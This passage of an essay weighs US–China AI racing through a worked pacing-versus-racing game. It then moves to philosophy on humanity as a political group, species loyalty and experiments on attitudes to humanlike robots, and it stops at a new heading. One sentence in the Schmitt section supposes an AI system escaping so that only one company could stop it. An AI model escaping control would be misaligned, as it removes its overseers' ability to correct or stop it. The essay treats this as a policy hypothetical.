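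By early December it was unclear whether the dialogue and the incident channel were working. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Bessent and He did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a scientist who advises the Chinese government, said that "Development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. The two countries had not agreed on what counts as an AI accident or which accidents they must report through the channel, and Gong Ke, another senior Chinese AI expert, proposed that they do so as a practical next step.

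On 4 December China accused the United States, without naming it, of creating a "technological iron curtain" of export controls, A News reported in *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). By then Alibaba was training its next flagship model on its own chips. The American controls may have slowed some Chinese models, but they have also given China another reason to pursue sovereign AI that doesn't depend on the United States.

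### A game of pacing and racing

Both governments say that humans must stay in control of AI. A slower pace might make that more likely, but they aren't slowing down. A simple game with invented numbers shows how two countries could both prefer a joint slowdown and still race.

Each country can race to develop AI or pace, which means developing it slowly enough to check that it is safe. If both pace, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 for winning and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 4, since neither gains a clear lead and both spend heavily. Racing also risks a catastrophe in which each country would lose 20, even one that was pacing. The chance of catastrophe is p if one country races and q if both do. On average, then, a lone racer gets 10 − 20p, a lone pacer gets 1 − 20p, and two racers get 4 − 20q each.

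| Your country | The other country | Your payoff | p = 0.1, q = 0.15 | p = 0.3, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paces | Paces | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Paces | 10 − 20p | 8 | 4 |
| Paces | Races | 1 − 20p | −1 | −5 |
| Races | Races | 4 − 20q | 1 | −4 |

With the smaller chances of catastrophe, each country does best by racing, whatever the other does. If the other country paces, racing yields 8 instead of 6, and if the other races, it yields 1 instead of −1. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 6 each if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not fix it, because each country would race even if it were certain the other would pace.

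With the larger chances, each country's best choice depends on what its rival does. If the rival paces, pacing brings 6 and racing brings 4. If the rival races, racing brings −4 and pacing brings −5. The game has become a stag hunt, in which each country wants to pace if the other will. This happens once p passes 0.2, where the payoff from racing against a pacing rival, 10 − 20p, equals the 6 from pacing. The greater danger then gives the two countries a reason to cooperate, but they can still end up racing.

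The game also shows how much the countries must trust each other. Suppose Washington thinks the chance that Beijing will pace is t. With the larger dangers, pacing is worth 6t − 5(1 − t) on average and racing 4t − 4(1 − t), so Washington should pace if t is above one third. If p were only 0.22 and q 0.32, t would have to be above 71 percent. When the danger is only just large enough for the countries to want a deal, each should pace only if it is fairly sure the other will too.

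In each version, joint pacing is better for both countries than joint racing, so pacing is a shared interest in the full sense. The versions differ in whether either country would act on that interest. Cruz and Johnson reason as though the rival will race, and if it will, racing is the better choice for the United States at both levels of danger. They leave out the possibility that the rival would pace if the United States did, and the greater danger changes the better choice only in that case.

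If a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe by more than 15 percentage points, each country should pace even if it expects the other to race. For example, if the chance rises from 30 to 50 percent, joint racing brings −6, which is worse than pacing alone. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100 instead of 20, a 4 percent chance of one would be enough to make pacing the best reply to a pacer, and a second racer would only have to add 3 percentage points to make pacing best in every case. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone and someone who expects a few bad power cuts therefore face different payoffs, even if they agree about how likely an accident is.

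### What the game leaves out

The countries also need to agree about how great the danger is. If Washington thinks it is small and Beijing thinks it is large, Washington will race whatever happens, and Beijing, knowing this, will race too. Scientists on both sides can help by persuading their own leaders as well as each other. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, has warned that the danger of human extinction is "growing by the day".

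In the game each country chooses once, but real governments choose again every month and can respond to what they see, which makes a deal easier to keep. With the smaller dangers, a country that races against a pacer gains 2 this round but loses 5 in every later round if the other country responds by racing from then on. Keeping to the deal is better if the country values each round at least two sevenths as much as the one before it. This assumes there will be later rounds, but a catastrophe would end the game, and so might a lead so large that the country behind could no longer retaliate.

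Countries can also only punish cheating they can detect. A government can probably notice a huge new data centre, but not a better training method, which may fit on a few pages. To get around this, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI because its own security demands it, whatever the other does. Each could start immediately without trusting the other. In the game, however, if safety work cut the chances of catastrophe from the larger figures to the smaller ones, countries that were going to race anyway would get 1 instead of −4, but countries on the point of agreeing to pace would lose their reason to do so. Given how the two governments have behaved, the first effect seems more relevant.

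The United States and China are also not equal players. Hyams puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at about 5 percent, and he thinks they would probably slow down if American companies did, because much of China's progress comes from copying the abilities of American models. If so, the United States would lose less by pacing alone than the game assumes. Raising its payoff for pacing alone from 1 − 20p to 3 − 20p would make pacing its best choice in every case at the larger dangers. China's position is worse, because a country that is behind may fear that joint pacing would make its rival's lead permanent. But Chinese models were already level with American ones by some measures, so Hyams may be too confident.

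Several companies make many of these decisions. Altman has said that slowing down put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and a promise between governments would have to bind firms that are competing with each other as well as with foreign rivals.

Finally, each country in the game cares only about its own result. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he cares about being ahead for its own sake. In the minimal-group experiments, many people gave up money to keep their group in front. Suppose each government's payoff rises by a fixed amount for every point by which it leads and falls by the same amount for every point by which it trails. At the larger dangers, a lone racer gets 4 and the lone pacer −5, a lead of 9. If the fixed amount is more than about a fifth of a point, racing against a pacer is worth more than the 6 from joint pacing. The stag hunt then turns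 back into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the dangers are just as large.

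## What could bind humanity as a group

The United States and China would both gain from slowing AI development together, but each government answers only to its own people. Cooperation might be easier if enough citizens of both countries felt they belonged to one group. Carl Schmitt thought humanity could never be a political group, and social psychologists have found other reasons to doubt that humanity could hold people's loyalty.

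### A people without an enemy

Schmitt, in *The Concept of the Political*, defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy. An enemy in his sense is an organised body of people that another such body might have to fight, not a business competitor or someone hated personally. Humanity cannot be political in this sense, because any enemy it had would consist of human beings. Schmitt thought that if the whole world joined one organisation for trade and transport, its members would have no more in common than passengers on the same bus.

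He also distrusted anyone who claimed to act for humanity. Adapting a line from the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, he wrote that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". A state that claims to fight for humanity, a word that covers both sides, implies that its opponent is less than human, which gives it an excuse to fight more cruelly. Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, so he was not a disinterested critic of humanitarian ideals, but his warning can be right whatever his motives.

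The pro-human campaigns are an obvious test of Schmitt's fear. The campaign page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* claims to speak for humanity against particular humans when it demands that "we the people", and not just Musk and Altman, be at the centre of AI development. But Schmitt himself observed that eighteenth-century writers used the idea of humanity to attack the privileges of the aristocracy. This was not dishonest, because a nobleman who lost his privileges still had the same rights as everyone else, as would a billionaire who had to obey a safety law. Steve Bannon came much closer to what Schmitt feared when he called, in a speech about the danger to mankind, for Chinese nationals in American laboratories to be sent home.

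Schmitt wrote that humanity has no enemy "at least not on this planet", so machines might seem to provide one. But an enemy in his sense is an organised opponent, which rules out a faulty system that shuts down a port, just as it rules out a flood. A large population of AI agents with common goals and weapons might qualify, if we drop Schmitt's assumption that enemies are people.

Even then, humanity would have no way of deciding that it was at war. Schmitt held that a people exists politically only while it decides for itself who its enemy is, and that whoever protects others ends up deciding for them. Suppose an AI system escaped and only one company could stop it. Other countries would have to accept that company's view, or its government's, on whether the system was an enemy, an accident or a rival's weapon. Although humanity would have an enemy to fight, the strongest power would also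 have a better excuse than before to speak for everyone.

### Too large to feel like a group

In *The Social Self* (1991), the psychologist Marilynn Brewer proposed that people have opposing needs to belong and to be different from others. Her theory, optimal distinctiveness, holds that people avoid seeing themselves in ways that are too personal or too inclusive, and prefer groups that satisfy both needs. BCcampus' *Optimal Distinctiveness Theory* explains that as a group grows, it feels less exclusive and its members become keener to stand out. Humanity is the extreme case because it includes everyone, so belonging to it doesn't set anyone apart from other people.

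Machines could be an outsider that makes people more aware of being human. Someone whose colleagues are mostly AI agents may notice it in a way that office workers in 1990 did not.

But people want more from a group than a contrast with outsiders. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Sense of Belonging*, Brewer showed that people attach themselves to groups for trust and security. Machines do not make the other eight billion people more trustworthy. A caller who proves he is human may still be a fraudster, and his victims will probably turn to relatives, colleagues or fellow believers for help.

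People can act on large loyalties through small groups, however, as when a church collects money for famine relief abroad. Its members can find trust and distinctiveness in the congregation while helping strangers. Sabet, responding to an essay on global solidarity by Richard Falk, argues that a universal identity could accommodate and complement people's smaller affiliations. This is compatible with Brewer's theory, but the theory implies that humanity will rarely be the first group people turn to.

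### Everyone's own version of "human"

Another obstacle is ingroup projection, the tendency to assume that a larger group resembles one's own. The European Association of Social Psychology's *The Legacy of European Social Psychology* gives the example of the French coming to see themselves as more typical Europeans than people of other nations. Waldzus, Mummendey and Wenzel (2005) add that people then treat another group's difference as a departure from the norm, which seems to justify a low opinion of that group.

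The pattern appears even in trivial groups. Riders of choppers and riders of sport bikes each thought their own kind were the more typical bikers. Germans linked more German traits with the word "Europeans" than Italians did, and Italians did the same with Italian traits. People even judge their own group's traits, good or bad, to be more human than another group's.

A machine outsider could make this worse. Wenzel et al. explain that a group gains status from being typical of a larger group that people value. If machines made people prouder of being human, groups would gain more status from being seen as the most typical humans. Amy Kremer of Humans First holds that AI systems cannot acquire souls. An evangelical who thinks the soul is what separates people from machines may conclude that an atheist misunderstands what it means to be human. A trade unionist might instead define being human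 by work, and a mathematician might define it by reason.

The danger depends on which trait people choose. Everyone has a body and will die, and no nation or faith can claim to be better in these respects. But these facts may not be enough for people who want "human" to stand for something they admire. Roshi Naidoo writes in *Strangers when we meet* that "there is no neutral conception of humanity for us all to belong to". Psychologists who study ingroup projection suggest picturing the larger group as diverse, so that no single type sets the norm. They also warn that subgroups can quarrel over how diverse the larger group is.

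### A group without an outsider

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, denies that a group needs outsiders. The argument he rejects starts from individuals. On a view that goes back to Hegel, people can see themselves as selves only if others whom they recognise also recognise them. The philosopher Charles Taylor adds that a sense of self develops only through dialogue. If the same holds for groups, a group would need another group to recognise it or talk to it.

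Abizadeh argues that individuals' need for recognition from others does not show that humanity needs recognition from an outside group. He calls that inference a compositional fallacy, which means assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. A village can go on talking without another village, even though each child in it needs other people to learn to talk. In the same way, human beings could give one another all the recognition they need.

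Abizadeh also thinks Schmitt confuses internal sovereignty, which is final authority over the people in a territory, with external sovereignty, which is independence from outsiders. Modern states have both, so the two look inseparable. But a global authority could run courts and settle disputes without any foreign state to be independent of. Abizadeh accepts that a global identity may face many obstacles, but says that "metaphysical impossibility and conceptual confusion are not among them". His argument counters a supposed proof that a global identity is impossible, but doesn't show that such an identity is likely.

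Some psychology supports him. In a later article, Brewer argues that attachment to one's own group arises independently of conflict with others, so people can favour insiders without hating outsiders. But Tajfel and Turner's theory suggests that people would still want something to compare their group with, even if they did not hate it.

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt suggests that humanity could compare itself with its own past. He predicts that states will eventually accept a global monopoly on legitimate organised violence, and guesses that this will happen within a century. He argues that people and states fight to be recognised as equals, but better weapons make fighting more destructive. Small states and terrorists also become able to threaten great powers, until even the strongest prefer a common authority. Thomas Friedman's example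 of two men in a cave with a laptop would fit this account.

Wendt argues that a world state, which would have no foreigners to define itself against, could define itself against the age of war that came before it, much as Germany today defines itself partly by its difference from the Nazi state. He sets aside the possibility of extraterrestrials, so his argument does not depend on a hostile machine either. He also argues that groups will join a larger identity only if it recognises their differences, so nations could survive within it.

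Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. He argues that very little except death is beyond the power of human free will, and that people can therefore prevent a world state. In a later lecture published by the World Government Research Network, Wendt still calls a world state inevitable but says that the explanation must include a case for its being desirable. This supports Shannon's objection, because people who need to be persuaded that a world state is desirable can refuse it.

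The past is also an awkward outsider for humanity to unite against, because people inherit different parts of it. A former colony and its former ruler could both promise never to go back, but "we used to fight each other" poorly describes a history in which one conquered the other. The geographer David Featherstone argues that visions of global solidarity have to engage with unequal power between the global North and South, and he points to climate justice groups that try to build solidarity starting from this inequality.

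### Five possible bonds

If humanity does not need an enemy, something else has to hold it together. The table compares five candidates, including the common enemy.

| Possible bond | Does it cover everyone? | Does it move people? | Does it survive if AI turns out friendly? | Does it enable joint action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common enemy | Only if no humans own it or side with it | Strongly, perhaps briefly | No | Yes, if people agree on who the enemy is |
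| Shared interests | Survival nearly does, the others less so | Mostly when the stakes are personal | In part | Only if somebody compensates the losers |
| Common nature or dignity | Yes | Some people, often through a religion | Yes, unless it depends on outperforming machines | Not by itself |
| Common future | Yes, including people not yet born | Perhaps more than they realise | Yes | Not by itself |
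| Joint commitment | Only those who take part | Through obligation more than feeling | Yes | Yes |

If people came to value the unity that a common enemy brings, they would also have a reason to exaggerate how hostile AI is, and to be disappointed if it turned out to be friendly.

### Where human interests diverge

People who speak of humanity's interests in AI usually mean survival, control over the future, livelihood and being needed. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, apart from the few who would welcome machine successors. The interest in control is less widely shared. People who cannot vote or leave their country have little control over the future now, and would gain little if the humans who kept control were their rulers. Livelihood separates shareholders, who could live on AI profits, from workers, who have only their labour to sell.

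Rich and poor people alike can lack others who need them, and a friendly AI that did everything well might make this problem worse. But people mostly want particular others to need them. A nurse whose patients prefer a machine will not find much comfort in the thought that humanity values her. Billions of people could want to be needed without having a shared interest, just as applicants for the same job all want it but compete with each other.

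People who all want to survive still disagree about how much risk to take for AI's benefits. Suppose a person's life is worth 100 to them now, and would be worth 100 + g if fast AI development went well, but 0 if it killed everyone. If the risk of it killing everyone is r, fast development is worth (1 − r) × (100 + g) on average. For that person, the gamble is worth taking if r is below g ÷ (100 + g). The gains in the table are invented.

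| Person | Gain if fast AI goes well (g) | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer with no doctor or agronomist nearby | 100 | 50% |
| Shareholder in an AI company | 50 | 33% |
| Office worker who keeps their job | 5 | 5% |
| Translator who loses their job | −20 | None |
| Person born in 2100 | 0 | None |

The person born in 2100 gains nothing from faster development if slower development would have brought the same benefits by then. The farmer's tolerance for risk fits the polls in which people in India and China were far more hopeful about AI than Americans were. The shareholder may be less willing to gamble than the table suggests, because more money does little for someone already rich. All five want to survive, but they would disagree about a pause even if they agreed about the danger.

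In *The Elusive Cosmopolitan Ideal*, the sociologist Craig Calhoun makes a related criticism of people who see themselves as citizens of the world. He thinks they underestimate inequality, which lets some people face the world as individuals while others need collective support. A shareholder with two passports is free to think about humanity in general, while a farmer may depend on a village or a government.

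Age also divides people over how fast to develop AI. Suppose a woman of 70 has a disease that will kill her in ten years unless AI helps find a cure. Fast development has a 50 percent chance of producing the cure in time and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Slow development lowers these chances to 10 and 1 percent. Her chance of surviving is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48 percent, with fast development and 0.99 × 0.1, or about 10 percent, with slow development. Her healthy granddaughter does better with slow development, which raises her chance of avoiding the catastrophe from 95 to 99 percent.

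Payments could align some of these interests. If the shareholder gave the translator 25 of the 50 points, the shareholder would be 25 ahead and the translator 5 ahead, so both would gain from AI that went well. But the shareholder would have to pay after AI had made the translator's work worthless, when the translator could no longer strike, so an institution would have to enforce the payment. No payment could compensate the person who would have been born in 2100 for a catastrophe that prevented their birth.

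### A common nature

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, thought that reason made all people citizens of one city. The Stoic Hierocles pictured each person surrounded by circles of family, more distant relatives, fellow citizens and the whole human race. He advised people to draw the outer circles inward, for example by calling cousins brothers. But the city also included the gods, because they too had reason. An AI system that really reasoned would presumably qualify as a citizen, while a baby would not qualify until it developed reason. The Stoic bond would still hold between people in a world with friendly AI, but it would not be specific to humans.

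The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, with no votes against and eight abstentions. Its drafters described all human beings as "born free and equal in dignity and rights" and as having reason and conscience. They left out God and nature as sources of dignity, which made it easier for countries with different beliefs to agree. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled a remark that the experts agreed on the rights on condition that nobody asked them why. The coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration attracted a wide range of signatories in much the same way. A text that omits its reasons may inspire fewer people, though dissidents in many countries have risked prison by appealing to the Universal Declaration.

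In his first encyclical, a letter to the whole Catholic Church, Pope Leo XIV expresses the conviction that people "always transcend the sum of their achievements", their data profiles and any technical simulation, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). His reason is that they are called to a fullness of life, which they find in relationships and in giving themselves to others. He signed the letter on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on capital and labour, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

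Dignity of this kind does not depend on performance, so AI cannot take it away by performing better. This is an advantage over reason as a basis for human worth. However, the explanation is theological, and non-believers may accept the conclusion without being moved by it. Many of them already see their own children in a similar way, loving them regardless of what they achieve. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to the species simply because it is ours, which would need no religious basis.

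But people can recognise someone's dignity without doing anything for them. Someone may sincerely believe that a stranger abroad is their equal and still vote against a tax that would help that stranger. *From identity to solidarity*, an essay in the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that the popular word "identity" often obscures the question of how much people owe to "our own kind" and how much to strangers.

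### A common future

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people depend on future strangers more than they realise. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. He thinks many of them would lose interest in long-term projects such as cancer research, and perhaps in some everyday pleasures.

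Their distress might come from the thought that the people they love would die early. To rule this out, Scheffler borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no new people are born. He expects a similar loss of purpose, which must then come from the absence of future people, whom nobody alive has met. He concludes that in some respects their coming into existence matters more to us than our own survival, since we carry on with our lives knowing that we and everyone we love will die.

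If he is right, humans already share something important that doesn't depend on an outsider. It includes people not yet born, whom arguments from present interests tend to neglect. National hopes also depend on humanity's future. A Welsh speaker may care more about the future of Welsh than about the future of humanity, but once humans die out, nobody will speak Welsh unless machines do.

Scheffler's claim about how people would react is a conjecture, and his critics disputed it in the same book. Susan Wolf questioned whether despair would be the right response, since people would still have reason to care for one another. Harry Frankfurt thought many activities, such as listening to music, would keep their value even if no one came after us. Perhaps some people would lose heart and others would hardly change how they lived.

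The scenario can be extended to include AI. Suppose humanity became infertile but machines carried on curing diseases and writing Welsh poetry. Someone who regards machines as humanity's children might find this consoling. Someone who still despaired would have learned that the work mattered to them less than the people it was for. If instead humanity survived and friendly AI did all the cancer research, people would still have descendants but might feel that they had little to pass on to them.

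Caring about the future does not by itself get people to act together, because everyone might want humanity to continue and still leave the effort to others.

### Joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that people can form a group without liking or resembling one another. Her best-known example is two people walking together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Gilbert explains that each openly showed a readiness to walk together, and this created a joint commitment that neither can cancel alone. Two enemies could make a joint commitment to keep a truce, so the idea suits Washington and Beijing well.

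Gilbert thinks a large population can be jointly committed even if its members never meet, provided that they openly express their readiness and this is common knowledge. Humanity as a whole has not done this. A herder who has never heard of an AI treaty has not committed to keeping it, even if a president signs it on the herder's behalf. The commitments that exist are mostly among states.

Joint commitments can achieve a lot. The Soviet Union proposed a global campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958 and donated large quantities of vaccine, and the United States provided money and experts. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated. The two countries stayed rivals throughout, so the campaign is better evidence for joint commitment than for a common human identity. It was also easier than slowing AI development would be, because neither country gained an advantage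 from keeping smallpox.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group agent has to act on its judgements and goals and keep them reasonably consistent. Majority voting cannot guarantee that consistency. Suppose three blocs of countries agree that they should ban an AI system if and only if it is dangerous and inspectors can verify the ban. If one bloc believes both conditions hold, the second believes only that the system is dangerous, and the third believes only that inspectors can verify the ban, then a majority will accept each condition but a majority will also reject the ban.

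| | Is the system dangerous? | Can inspectors verify a ban? | Should we ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for a ban while a majority rejects the ban itself. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent judgements if it allows members to hold any consistent set of views, treats them equally, and settles every question in the same way, using only their views on that question.

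One solution is to vote on the reasons and let the conclusion follow. The three blocs would then ban the system, although two of them oppose a ban. Bloc B could foresee this and defeat the ban by pretending to think the system safe. A group agent therefore needs members who will answer honestly and accept decisions that most of them did not want. People who lose a national election often accept the result partly because they regard the winners as compatriots. A world institution would have much less of this loyalty, so even a joint commitment would probably need some support from dignity or a common future.

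People have more to fear from an institution that has more power to enforce its decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes the objection, found in Kant, that a world government would become a global tyranny that its subjects might be unable to escape. Schmitt asked who would hold the "frightening power" of a worldwide economic and technical organisation, and an institution that controlled advanced AI would have more of it than he could have foreseen.

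People might be tempted to leave enforcement to machines. Naidoo recalls the 1951 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, in which an alien visitor explains that other planets have given a race of robots absolute power to punish aggression, and that Earth must live in peace or be destroyed. That arrangement would cover everyone and solve the problem of joint action, but people would keep the peace out of fear of the robots, without any commitment to one another.

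## Whether humans are right to side with humans

If machines drew humans together, people would start to favour one another because they belong to the same species. Most people now condemn anyone who favours their own race, so they would need to explain why favouring their own species is any better.

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks humans are wrong to give extra weight to the interests of their own species. *All Animals Are Equal* (Singer, 1989) starts from the principle that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. Racists break this principle by giving more weight to the interests of their own race. Singer thinks people do the same when they discount a pig's pain because it is a pig's, and he calls this speciesism. He was writing about animals, but his principle would apply to any machine that had interests.

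Bernard Williams's posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006) defends the loyalty that Singer attacks. Williams agreed that people favour humans as such, but thought they had nothing to apologise for.

### Being human as a reason

Williams thinks that nothing matters to the universe, so humans are neither important nor insignificant in absolute terms. Someone who puts humans first need only be claiming that humans matter more to us. Williams never makes the stronger claim that a human life is worth more than a whale's on some common scale, because he doesn't believe such a scale exists.

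Williams notes that when we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking anything else about them. Racists and sexists, he argues, rarely relied on "he's black" or "she's a woman" alone. When challenged, they claimed that black people or women were less intelligent, which was false and helped to sustain the discrimination. People who believe in human rights don't usually need a further claim like this. They could point to language or technology, but it is hard to see why humans having a literature would make it acceptable to eat pigs and not people. Williams admits that this difference from racism and sexism doesn't prove the preference for humans innocent, since a prejudice might be so deep that nobody can give reasons for it.

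The usual alternative is that capacities such as self-awareness and reason matter. Singer holds that these make it worse to kill a person than to kill most animals. Williams asks why they should count. If they count because we value them, human beings count for the same reason. If the world is simply better for containing them, whether or not we value them, we are again imagining that the universe itself prefers some things to others.

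*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes from the College of Charleston, contains a good objection to this. Someone who values complex culture can apply the same standard to animals and may find that some of them deserve better treatment, whereas "because it's human" can never favour anyone but humans. Capacities are therefore a better kind of reason for people who worry about being self-serving, even if both reasons start from what humans happen to care about.

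Williams also attacks the impartial standpoint from which loyalty to humans looks like a bias. Some utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, imagine an ideal observer who takes in all the suffering in the world and cares about it equally. Williams thinks anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reports that Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu both replied that the observer would take in the world's happiness as well. Grau, who defends Williams, doubts that this happiness would be much consolation. He may be right, but a judge can weigh a tenant's interests against a landlord's without feeling either one's distress, and impartiality may require no more than that.

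None of this justifies cruelty. Williams says people have reason to extend their sympathy to animals, and that doing so is itself a human disposition, as the word "humane" suggests. He also grants that critics of speciesism are often right about particular policies.

### The wiser aliens

Animals can't ask humans to justify themselves, so Williams thinks the only question about them is how we should treat them. He therefore imagines aliens who can ask. They are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much species loyalty or cultural independence makes societies unstable, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

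Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters organising under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". He compares them to an ethnic group that resists assimilation, such as the Basques. In that dispute, loyalty to one's species would be an ordinary ethical idea, and he thinks the same idea already makes us send help to people in a burning building. We have never had to spell it out, because no other creature could appeal to a loyalty of its own in reply.

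The collaborators would say that they were following principles any reasonable being could accept. Williams asks how far they would go if the aliens studied our history and concluded that this part of the universe would never improve until humans were gone. A collaborator who hesitated then couldn't rule out that the hesitation was one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

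The story is persuasive, but perhaps because many people would object to anyone altering a population's minds without its consent, rather than because they are loyal to humans. We can test this by imagining humans as the wise managers and some less orderly aliens as the ones about to lose their culture. If those aliens would be entitled to resist us, then at least part of our objection is to the managing itself, and that part gives us no special reason to favour humans.

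Williams also notes that many people dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans dominate the other animals and, so far, their machines. A superintelligence could make humans a subordinate group, like the Basques. People who now see loyalty to humanity as prejudice could then come to see it as self-defence.

### Singer and Savulescu reply

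Singer answers Williams's question by saying that he is on the side that does what is right. According to Grau, Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if one did, he says, we should reject the instinct to back our own species, just as we should reject the instinct to back our own tribe, right or wrong.

Savulescu replies that genetic engineering might one day produce people who were far wiser and kinder than anyone alive but could no longer have children with the rest of us. He thinks we would have duties to them because they would be persons, with capacities such as consciousness and reason. Species is only a matter of chromosomes and who can breed with whom, and in his view neither has moral weight in itself. He also imagines us discovering that half of all humans are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably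 wouldn't be much bothered, so he concludes that species can't be what we care about.

Grau replies that "human being", in Williams's sense, is not a genetic term. People used the idea to mean the kind of creature they were long before anyone knew about chromosomes. Our silicon neighbours would still be human in that sense, so our calm reaction to them doesn't show that humanity is unimportant to us. Patrone (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*.

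Savulescu holds that moral status depends on capacities and comes in degrees, which uncomfortably implies that more capable beings have a stronger claim to live. Grau quotes him accepting that on this view "smarter people DO have more of a right to live", and that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Savulescu thinks humans could still resist aliens who wanted to kill them, but on grounds of self-interest, which he says might also justify a soldier's desertion. Grau points out that this doesn't show that resisting would be morally right.

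Williams's supporters can answer the comparison with racism by pointing out that loyalty to the species excludes no human. It covers newborn babies and people with advanced dementia without requiring them to pass a test. Singer and Savulescu would find it harder to offer the same assurance. In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), Singer argues that we should stop believing in the equal value of human life and adopt a graduated view that also covers animals. Many people will find that a good reason to prefer Williams. But it shows only that loyalty to the species is good for humans, since pigs are no better off when the people who eat them treat one another as equals.

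People can also be wrong about other species without being prejudiced against them. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends the philosopher Shelly Kagan's conclusion that someone can be a speciesist without being prejudiced, but it offers a new argument because many philosophers found Kagan's unsatisfactory. The psychological evidence is mixed. The psychologist Lucius Caviola and his colleagues found that people who give animals less moral weight also tend to score higher on racism and sexism. However, scores on Ladak's scale of bias against AI had little or no correlation with other prejudices.

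### How people judge a perfect robot

In *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (2025), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied how people would react to robots that looked and behaved exactly like humans. No such robots exist, so in most of the experiments the researchers showed participants a picture of a real person and told some of them it was a robot. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, except in Study 6, where the scale went up to 100.

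| Study | Participants | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | Labelled photographs of people as humans or as robots | Comfort was 7.0 with "humans", 5.7 with "robots" and 4.3 with pictures of today's robots |
| 2 | 301 | Said that the human or robot worked in a pharmacy | Comfort was 9.1 with the human and 5.4 with the robot; ratings for consciousness and a soul were 8.6 and 1.7 |
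| 3 | 201 | Said that the robot was indistinguishable from humans in every way | Participants rated the human's service 6.8 and the robot's 5.3 |
| 4 | 200 | Played a professor's argument that robots could, or could not, have conscious minds | Comfort in a shop with robot staff was 5.1 after the first argument and 3.9 after the second |
| 5 | 610 | Let some participants rate a "human" shop worker before revealing a robot | Ratings were 5.5 after the surprise, 5.7 for a robot they knew about from the start and 6.4 for a human |
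| 6 | 519 | Said that some robots would die from working in radioactive mines | Moral concern was 35 for these robots, 49 for robots that wore out with age and 51 when the researchers mentioned neither |

In Study 3, the beliefs that the robot was not alive and that it lacked qualities such as consciousness, a soul and empathy statistically accounted for its lower ratings. In Study 5, the 65 percent of participants with the most speciesist attitudes to robots rated the robot they knew about from the start below the human, while the rest rated the two about equally. The professor's argument in Study 4 made people more comfortable with robots but also strengthened their feeling that robots blurred the line between humans and machines.

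De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots humanlike qualities in order to favour their own species. The first five experiments are weak evidence for that motive. Nobody knows whether a machine that behaved exactly like a person would be conscious, so participants who doubted it may have been making a reasonable guess.

Study 6 is harder to explain in this way, because everyone read about the same kind of robot and only its fate differed. Participants thought the robots that would die in the mines were less able to understand harm (40 out of 100) than the robots that would wear out with age (49), even though having a dangerous job is not evidence that a robot understands less. The researchers compare this with a finding that people think kangaroos suffer less once they are labelled as food. However, some participants may have assumed that a mining company would order robots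 that didn't mind the work, and the difference was modest (about 0.3 standard deviations).

These results count against part of Williams's defence. He distinguished loyalty to humans from racism partly because it doesn't depend on convenient claims about the outsiders. Savulescu objected that humanists could make bad excuses too, such as that humans have souls. Before the experiments, De Freitas and colleagues interviewed people about perfectly humanlike robots. Many of them said that being a living organism has value in itself, which is close to Williams's position, but they also said that robots would have no soul. If machines had minds, people could keep a human identity that relied on denying it only by ignoring the evidence.

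### AI as the other

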